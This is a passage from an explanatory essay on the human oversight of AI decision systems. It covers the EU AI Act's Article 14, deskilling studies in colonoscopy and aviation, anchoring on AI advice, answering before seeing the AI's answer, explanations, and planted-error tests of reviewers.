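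Green's evidence runs to about 2021 and includes an exception, in which staff who screened reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Later evidence is also more mixed than his conclusion suggests. Clinicians' overrides did more good than harm in three of the seven data sets that Campagner and colleagues analysed. So it seems too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms, but an organisation has no good reason to assume its own staff can until it has counted their overrides.

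Green's argument about false security doesn't depend on how good people are at catching errors. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any decision, and that its quality matters if it is. In his view, the court relied on judges' discretion to settle its doubts about the tool when it should have examined the tool more closely.

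He gives a similar account of the Detroit police, who arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had plainly failed to check the match properly. But the chief and the companies had decided to use a system with that record, and they could blame the people required to review its matches.

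### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and policing. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As Sterz and colleagues explain, the system and the measures around it must enable the overseer, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

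- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

When a system remotely identifies people by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

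These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of what people use them for, such as selecting job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

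The list matches the premises about evidence and authority fairly well. Understanding and interpreting the system give the overseer some of the knowledge she needs, and the powers to override and stop it let her act. The law does much less to ensure that she notices errors. It calls for her to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments in medicine and aviation give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Sterz and colleagues call the list a loose collection that mixes concrete items, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits. The list also omits the system's inputs, although a wrong input can be the easiest error for a person to catch.

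Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and courts will eventually have to decide what that means. They could require providers to show, with figures, that typical overseers catch a reasonable share of errors. Otherwise, a provider could supply a manual, a warning about bias and a stop button, and still have overseers who perform like the participants in the heart-sound experiment. The same worry applies in the United States, where, according to Spatola, states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are building rules for government AI that require human review. He warns policymakers not to "confuse human presence with human judgment".

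### What is left of the safeguard

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. Someone who loses a benefit or a job offer because of an algorithm may want a person who can explain the decision, hear an objection and change the result. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions. A reviewer who handles such an objection is also better placed to catch errors than one who approves outputs all day, because the person objecting brings facts that may not be in the system, and errors are likely to be more common among disputed decisions than among all decisions.

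This supports a right of appeal more than it supports having a person approve every output. Green points out that such a right puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, who may not know they can complain and may wait a long time for a remedy. Accountability also requires that the named person could have seen the error and stopped it. Otherwise, the organisation has only chosen in advance who will take the blame, making that person a "moral crumple zone".

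Another reply is that a safeguard can be useful even if it often fails. In the heart-sound experiment, participants with a system that was always wrong still got 58% of the answers right by overriding it. Few participants noticed the system's decline, but in a hospital it may take only one person to report a fault. If each of 20 physicians independently has a 12.5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.875²⁰, or about 93%. This calculation is optimistic because colleagues who work with the same system and have heard the same accuracy figure may all miss the same signs. Anyone who does notice still has to report it to someone who will take it seriously despite the false alarms.

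Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a malfunctioning system, because they can track its results across many patients. The invented physician's disagreements with the AI would rise from 26% to 44% if its accuracy fell from 90% to 60%. She might not notice this over ten patients, but a hospital that recorded every disagreement could see it clearly over a few hundred. Somebody would then have to find out whether the system, the physicians or the patients had changed.

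Such monitoring protects future patients much better than it protects the patient whose result is wrong today. It also works only if the organisation measures the right thing. The software company that wanted to double its output tracked merged pull requests, and that number did not show that people had stopped commenting on much of the code.

Green wants government agencies to justify in writing, before they adopt an algorithm, why it suits the decision, and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. This process would be slow, and an agency can't fully test how its staff will oversee a system before they have used it. A trial period with known errors planted among the outputs would provide at least some evidence of whether the oversight works. Mitchell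 and colleagues suggest continuing to plant such errors after deployment to check whether reviewers still catch them.

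## Loss of skill through long use

A reviewer who catches planted errors this year may miss them in three years, because the AI system will have been doing the work that kept her in practice. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that process operators would lose their skills in this way. People usually call this deskilling, a word that covers three different problems.

A doctor who examines the bowel by colonoscopy, using software that draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, may lose some of her own skill at finding polyps. Without the boxes, she then misses a flat polyp she would have found five years ago, however hard she tries. Or she may still be able to find it, but have lost the habit of searching carefully or the confidence to trust what she sees. A younger colleague who trained with the boxes may never have learned to find it.

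To show that people have lost a skill, a researcher has to test them without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with people who did similar work without it. The decline should also persist for some time after they stop using AI. To show that people never acquired a skill, the researcher would randomly assign beginners to train with or without AI, then test them all without it. If people have only lost a habit, their performance should recover quickly once they have a reason to try. Most studies find only that unaided performance was lower, which is consistent with all three explanations.

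### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

Four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 for a randomised trial that used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

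The trial randomised which days had AI, not which patients came before or after its introduction, so this comparison isn't randomised. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work may have left doctors more tired or with less time. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

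Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge the rise in procedures and several other weaknesses. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly reflect an unusually good period followed by a normal one. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference, but the reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients. The study also lacked records of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they were searching less carefully.

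Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before the software was introduced, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas without AI, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills have declined. But the same figures could also appear if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

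Sánchez, whose review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among physicians, concludes that it is unclear how large or lasting such effects are. A Norwegian trial addresses the second question. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

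| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish decline may have been temporary. A temporary decline would suggest that the doctors had lost a habit more than a skill.

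The two results may not conflict. The interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had about two years of practice during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

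### What pilots keep and what they forget

Flying an airliner without automation takes some skills that are mostly hand-eye coordination and others that are mostly reasoning. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested both in 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. An experienced copilot carried out the tasks they gave him but offered no advice.

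The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft fairly well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with the automatic guidance and autopilot both off. They navigated much less well. Without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route, only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach (the climb away when a plane can't land) without a significant error. Seven misjudged where the missed approach should begin, and four failed to start a descent they had just read off the chart. The pilots had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, although 15 of the 16 could still tune the old radio equipment.

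The experimenters also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots:

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the problem | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
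| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many then had trouble dealing with it. With the first two faults, another instrument in the cockpit still read correctly, but about a third of the pilots didn't appear to look at it. With the airspeed fault, which resembles the one on Air France 447, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times before they resolved it.

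In terms of data/frame theory, the pilots noticed an anomaly, but many didn't go on to compare explanations. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to build a mental picture of the flight, rely on it and keep updating it. He called this "flat-out intellectual work", and it is close to a definition of sensemaking. If this part of flying fades first, that is worrying for people who work with AI systems, because those systems take over interpretation. A pilot who flies smoothly by hand could also easily overestimate how well he would cope with a puzzling fault.

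The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had tested them earlier in their careers. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in radio navigation, and none had practised it recently, so forgetting is a likely explanation. A 1971 study that Casner and colleagues cite tested pilots before and after four months without flying, and found the same split between hand-eye and cognitive skills.

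Some pilots may keep their reasoning skills by following what the automation does. About every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked the pilots in their study what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Either inattention had weakened these pilots' skills over the years, or they were less attentive in general.

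### Asking for answers

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their skills before they had the automation. Other experiments study people while they are practising. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people work through fraction problems, gave some of them GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then removed it without warning for the last three problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting it right.

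In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% of those who had worked alone, and skipped 20% compared with 11%. The researchers had excluded people who did badly during practice, which may have removed weaker participants from the control group while the AI hid them in the other. A second experiment used a pretest to avoid this, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. Its results depended a good deal on how people said they had used the AI:

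| | People | Solved without AI | Skipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI during practice | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Used AI mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Used AI for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Had AI but didn't use it | 37 | 89% | 7% |

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, but the people who asked for answers had missed the practice that the control group got. Their skipping suggests that some were also less willing to try. They may have been less motivated from the start, since they chose how to use the AI, although the groups did about equally well on the pretest.

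*The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) also compared kinds of help, using chatbots that gave people instructions, answers or both. In a later summary of his research, Spatola writes that direct answers in particular were associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at detecting even obvious errors. This finding matters more for human oversight than the fractions results, because an overseer is usually still using the AI system when it goes wrong. The effect resembles the cognitive surrender that Shaw and Nave describe, but Spatola's work also suggests that the form of the help may encourage it.

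Longer studies come closer to showing that people fail to acquire a skill. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, and another by Barcaui with similar results among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. Learners may do worse because AI replaces their own effort, rather than because of AI use itself. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tries to separate these explanations by measuring how much time people learning logic puzzles still spend solving problems on their own when help is available.

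### When AI help teaches

If lost effort is the problem, AI that leaves the learner some work to do should cause less harm. Bastani and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor partly avoided the later decline. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which students who could get AI help on demand learned less than those for whom the system decided when to help. This was true of beginners, advanced players and even the most motivated students.

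There is also evidence that people can learn from AI that gives direct answers. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with polyp-detection software later performed better colonoscopies than conventionally trained colleagues. The study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in ability could easily explain the result. But the software may well have taught them something, because a box around a polyp shows a beginner what to look for while she is looking.

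Shortcuts do not always cause measurable harm. In *Learning and engaging with AI* (Marois et al., 2026), 60 people answered essay questions using either web search or a chatbot. The two groups reported different amounts of effort but did about equally well on a surprise memory test.

Outcome feedback, which may also help people and AI achieve synergy, seems to teach people most when they have answered for themselves. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution. People who copied the AI's correct answers would rarely have seen a correction, and any they did see would have been of the AI's mistake rather than their own.

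### Which skills an overseer has to keep

People have long let skills lapse when tools made them unnecessary, often without regret, as with long division. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter replying to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills. If software reliably spots polyps, a doctor can spend less effort watching every frame and more on seeing the whole lining of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

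People need different skills when an AI system stops working than when it misleads them. Everyone knows when the software has stopped working, so a hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy or find a doctor who still works well without AI, and not every doctor has to keep the skill. A flight crew can't postpone a landing, so at least one of the pilots has to be able to fly the plane. When a system is misleading, nobody knows to call an expert, so the person looking at the output has to be using the skill already.

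An overseer can therefore usually stop doing calculations by hand if an independent system checks them, and can forget how to operate equipment that nobody will need again. But she needs to remain able to form a rough account of the case from evidence the AI system didn't supply. A nurse who no longer calculates sepsis scores still needs to examine the patient and know what a dialysis catheter means for the treatment. The overseer also needs to know which evidence is independent of the AI system, and to check it when something looks wrong. About a third of Casner's pilots apparently failed to make that check. Finally, she needs to be able to carry out the correction.

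The reallocation argument is weaker when the lost skill is the one needed to catch the system's errors. A doctor who concentrates on exposing the whole bowel will help the software, which can't mark what the camera never shows. But if the software misses a polyp in plain view, she could find it only with the frame-by-frame attention she has given up. It may be reasonable to accept this if the software misses fewer polyps than doctors used to, but the hospital should then stop relying on the doctor to catch that kind of error.

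The decision is harder to reverse for trainees. In another letter in the same exchange, Levartovsky and Kopylov warn that doctors using AI may wait for its markings instead of searching systematically, and that trainees might never develop the search patterns of the best endoscopists. A few weeks without the software may restore an experienced doctor's lost habit, but it wouldn't restore a skill that a trainee never learned.

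Even regular practice may not preserve the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems. The pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better on any of the three faults than those who didn't. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, so pilots would learn to recognise those but not how to diagnose a new one.

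## Independent judgement: ways of working meant to preserve it

An overseer who has kept her skills may still not use them if she sees the AI system's answer first. Designers have proposed several ways of working to keep her judgement independent, meaning that her errors don't simply follow the AI system's. In the strict statistical sense, an independent overseer is wrong just as often when the AI system is right as when it is wrong. Few overseers could meet that standard, because some cases are hard for both people and AI systems. A more realistic aim is for her not to get a case wrong that she would have got right alone.

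### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a program misreads 15 of 100 X-rays, and a radiologist reading alone gets 80% right, whether or not the program does. She will correctly read 12 of the 15 X-rays the program misreads, and each of those 12 disagreements could reveal a mistake. If she sees the program's answer first and goes along with it in half of those 12 cases, only six disagreements remain. On the other nine misread X-rays, the hospital sees two readers agree, but in six of those cases she agrees only because she saw the program's answer.

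The same thing happens with estimates. Suppose 30% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, a program estimates 50%, and a pathologist would have estimated 26% on her own. The average of the two estimates is 38%, which is 8 points too high. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who saw an AI system's estimate moved about halfway towards it on average, and further under time pressure. If this pathologist also moves halfway, she will answer 38%, which is sensible if she and the program are equally accurate. But if the hospital treats her answer as independent and averages it with the program's, the result is 44%, because the program's estimate now has three quarters of the weight.

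### Judging before seeing the advice

The simplest remedy is for the reviewer to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forms in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI system identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals and gave reasons for its suggestions. Depending on the forcing design, participants answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. In the ordinary designs, the suggestion and reasons appeared immediately.

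| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found the ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it in meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the designs made no difference. Since the advice was wrong for a quarter of the meals, the figures imply that people in the forcing designs did slightly worse when it was right (roughly 67% against 72%). Doubting good advice seems to have offset nearly all the benefit of doubting bad advice.

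The three forms worked about equally well, so the results give no reason to prefer answering first to a 30-second wait. People found the forcing designs more complex. When the advice was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thought clearly benefited.

Experts doing their own jobs might behave differently from online workers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and asked which of 33 findings each X-ray showed. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's predictions along with the image, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing the predictions. A red triangle marked every finding that the AI rated at 60% or higher.

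Radiologists who saw the triangles from the start reported 48% of the findings just above that line and 20% of those just below it. Those who answered before seeing the triangles reported 40% and 25%. The smaller gap in the second group suggests that findings above the line were somewhat more obvious anyway, and that the triangles account for the rest of the gap in the first group. The triangles had almost no such effect on findings that were critical for the animal, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over those.

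Answering first didn't take longer on average, which surprised the researchers, but it had another drawback. The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's predictions, or 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. In those disagreements, they were also less likely than the other group to say they would consult a colleague. The AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 90% for the radiologists who answered first and 91% for the others, so those who answered first kept their independence partly by disregarding predictions that were more accurate than their own.

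In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, Schlicker and colleagues found no overall benefit from answering first, and participants abandoned correct first answers to follow bad advice. The results of *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) fell between these two. Clinicians judged what was wrong with patients' throats, then saw a card with the AI's provisional category. Across 800 assessments, they corrected 99 wrong answers and changed 43 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 49.8% to 56.8%. The AI alone was right for 71.4% of the patients, so the clinicians left much of its help unused. Everyone answered first, so the study can't show whether this worked better than seeing the AI's category first.

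A first answer may therefore be more useful to the organisation than to the person who gives it. The recorded answer stays independent of the AI's advice whatever she decides later, so a hospital can compare it with the AI's answer and send disagreements to someone else.

The form should also let the reviewer write "I don't know". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, their accuracy was also about 18 percentage points lower, and higher stakes made no clear difference to either result. If the reviewer has already recorded that she doesn't know, her colleagues can at least see that the final answer came mostly from the AI.

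In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) propose extending the rule to teams by asking everyone who cares for a patient to review the diagnosis individually before they discuss it. They derive this from Weick's account of sensemaking, and argue that an explanation can do harm if it arrives before people have had time to reflect. No experiment has tested these proposals yet.

### When an explanation helps

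Designers add explanations so that a reviewer can check an answer without redoing the work. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, which included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The researchers then showed them predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased models, such as one trained to predict pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that influenced each prediction.

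| Change in accuracy | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased models, the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the loss (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't protect the clinicians. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient without pneumonia whose heatmap highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which reflects age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. A heatmap shows where a model found its evidence, but the reader still has to realise that highlighted bones are a bad sign.

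Heatmaps add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant.

A language model can give its reasons in words, which are easier to understand. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, and some of the radiologists had help from GPT-4. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

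The reasoning may account for only part of the advantage, because GPT-4 was itself right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%). The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant in the cases where every format was equally right or wrong. Spitzer and colleagues point out that looking only at those cases excludes the ones where the help mattered most. The correctness of an explanation also had little influence on whether radiologists followed the diagnosis. A faulty explanation should have put them off if they had been checking the reasoning closely.

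Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians who had been wrong accepted correct advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 92% of the time without a citation, but only 35% with one. The advice with citations may have differed in other ways, but many physicians probably took a citation as a reason to believe the answer.

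An explanation makes checking less work than redoing the task if it points to something specific that the reviewer can quickly compare with a source the AI didn't supply. The circuit-board inspectors in Senoner's experiment could do this because they had a picture of a faultless board. If a sepsis alert cites a laboratory value, a nurse can look it up in seconds, though this confirms only the value, not the diagnosis. A heatmap over a shadow on the lung saves a radiologist much less work. Explanations help least with omissions, because software can't point to something it missed.

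### Evidence for several hypotheses

A system could also withhold its verdict and help the reviewer test her own ideas. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed this in 2023 under the name "evaluative AI". *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Zheng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system as one that lets people consider several hypotheses and shows them the evidence for and against each. If a doctor suspected pneumonia and asked what counted against it, the system would list the raised eosinophil count, even if its own leading diagnosis was also pneumonia.

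Zheng and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure based on data/frame theory, with evidence in place of data and hypotheses in place of frames. The system extracts evidence from the raw information, retrieves hypotheses that might explain it, and scores each from 0 to 1 on how well it does. If no hypothesis reaches a set threshold, the person or the system looks for more evidence or more hypotheses, and the system scores them again.

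Their prototype helps dermatologists diagnose skin cancer. It first identifies visual features of a mole, such as streaks or a network of pigment, then suggests diagnoses based on those features and lists the evidence for and against each. If a dermatologist thinks the software got a feature wrong, she can correct it, and the suggestions change. She can also add her own diagnosis. Blue points mark evidence she has confirmed, and grey points mark the rest.

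The threshold gives the theory a rule for when to question a frame, which it lacked before. But the rule could stop the search too early. If the threshold is 0.7 and pneumonia scores 0.8, nothing prompts anyone to look for a drug reaction that would have scored 0.9.

Once the dermatologist has corrected a feature, the prototype's diagnosis also depends partly on her judgement, so its agreement with her is weaker evidence that she is right. A hospital that wanted an independent second opinion would have to save the diagnosis it made before she changed anything.

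Direct tests of these ideas are scarce. Miller's proposal was a conceptual framework, and Zheng and colleagues had not yet tested their prototype with dermatologists when they published. Jalaeian and colleagues similarly recommend that displays for complex, uncertain situations show continuous trends instead of categories that pop up, but the main evidence for their rules is practitioners' opinions.

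Showing people several possible answers may not preserve their independent judgement. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, some radiologists saw five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood and each with a short justification. When the top-ranked diagnosis was wrong, they chose it in 63% to 80% of cases, compared with 25% to 31% for radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis.

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to choose fluids and drugs for difficult sepsis cases. Depending on their group, the physicians saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. Five experts had rated every possible choice beforehand.

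| | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 47.1% | |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No group with AI differed significantly from physicians without it, but physicians shown a single recommendation did significantly better than those shown options to avoid. Physicians shown a single recommendation tended to adjust bad advice, often to a treatment one step away from it, such as a slightly different amount of fluid. Sivaraman and colleagues think the recommendation made them reconsider the patient, but only seven participants said the AI had this effect, five of whom were shown a single recommendation. Several physicians shown options to consider found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

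Neither experiment tested evaluative AI, because participants could not propose a hypothesis and ask for the evidence against it. But both are evidence against the assumption that people will think more independently simply because they see more options, since seeing five options from the same model may not help a person judge any of them.

### Planted errors

People who rarely come across a target become worse at finding one. To counter this, airport security software occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards tells the screener that it was a test. The screener sees more targets than she otherwise would, and the airport learns how many she catches.

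An organisation could do the same with AI output. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and the organisation plants 40 more, so that nearly 5% of what the reviewer sees is wrong. She catches 24 of the 40 planted errors (60%) and 6 real ones. If she catches real errors at the same rate, there were about 6 / 0.6 = 10, and she missed about four. With only 40 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 45% to 75%. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange because the real errors that everyone missed are unknown.

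*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a protocol for constructing such tests. It is meant for testing the judgement of AI systems in science, but much of it would suit human reviewers. Someone establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known error. The protocol also compares a neutral request with an explicit instruction to look for mistakes. With human reviewers, this comparison could separate those who lack the skill to find the error from those who have it but use it only when told to look. Applying the protocol to patient care would require validation on clinical cases.

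Planted errors also give reviewers prompt feedback, which was rare in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed. But each test takes time from real cases, and somebody has to make sure that a planted error never reaches a patient. Reviewers may also learn to recognise artificial errors, or start to see mistakes in good outputs. The case for using such tests to keep people alert to AI errors rests mainly on an analogy with searching for objects in images.

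### A reviewing procedure

A hospital could combine these measures as follows:

| Step | Basis |
| --- | --- |
| 1. The reviewer studies the case and records an answer, or "I don't know", before the AI's answer appears. | Mixed: people followed less wrong advice in two experiments, but a third found no benefit |
| 2. The AI's answer appears with a pointer to evidence that she can check against another source. | Some support from factory inspection; heatmaps failed on chest X-rays |
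| 3. If the answers differ, she names a fact that would decide between them and looks for it. | Theory alone |
| 4. If they still differ and the case is serious, a colleague who has seen neither answer reviews it. | Theory alone |
| 5. The software stores her first answer, the AI's answer and her final answer, and the hospital counts changes for better and for worse. | Sound as measurement; no evidence that it improves decisions by itself |
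| 6. The hospital plants known errors and tells the reviewer how she did. | Sound as measurement if the errors are realistic; theory alone as a way to keep her alert |

The third step comes from data/frame theory. The fourth comes from the arithmetic of independent errors, and crew resource management is a precedent for discussing disagreements openly. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends keeping the records in the fifth step and having reviewers document their overrides. The override form should be short so that paperwork doesn't discourage reviewers from overruling the AI.

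Nobody can do all this in 72 seconds per case. A hospital could apply the first four steps to its most serious cases and a random sample of the rest, and acknowledge that the other cases get no independent review. It could then use the records to judge whether the procedure needs to change. If reviewers change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones after seeing the AI's answer, the hospital should keep their first answers and send the cases where they disagree with the AI to someone else. If the AI turns out to be right in nearly all of those cases, the reviewers might do more good elsewhere.
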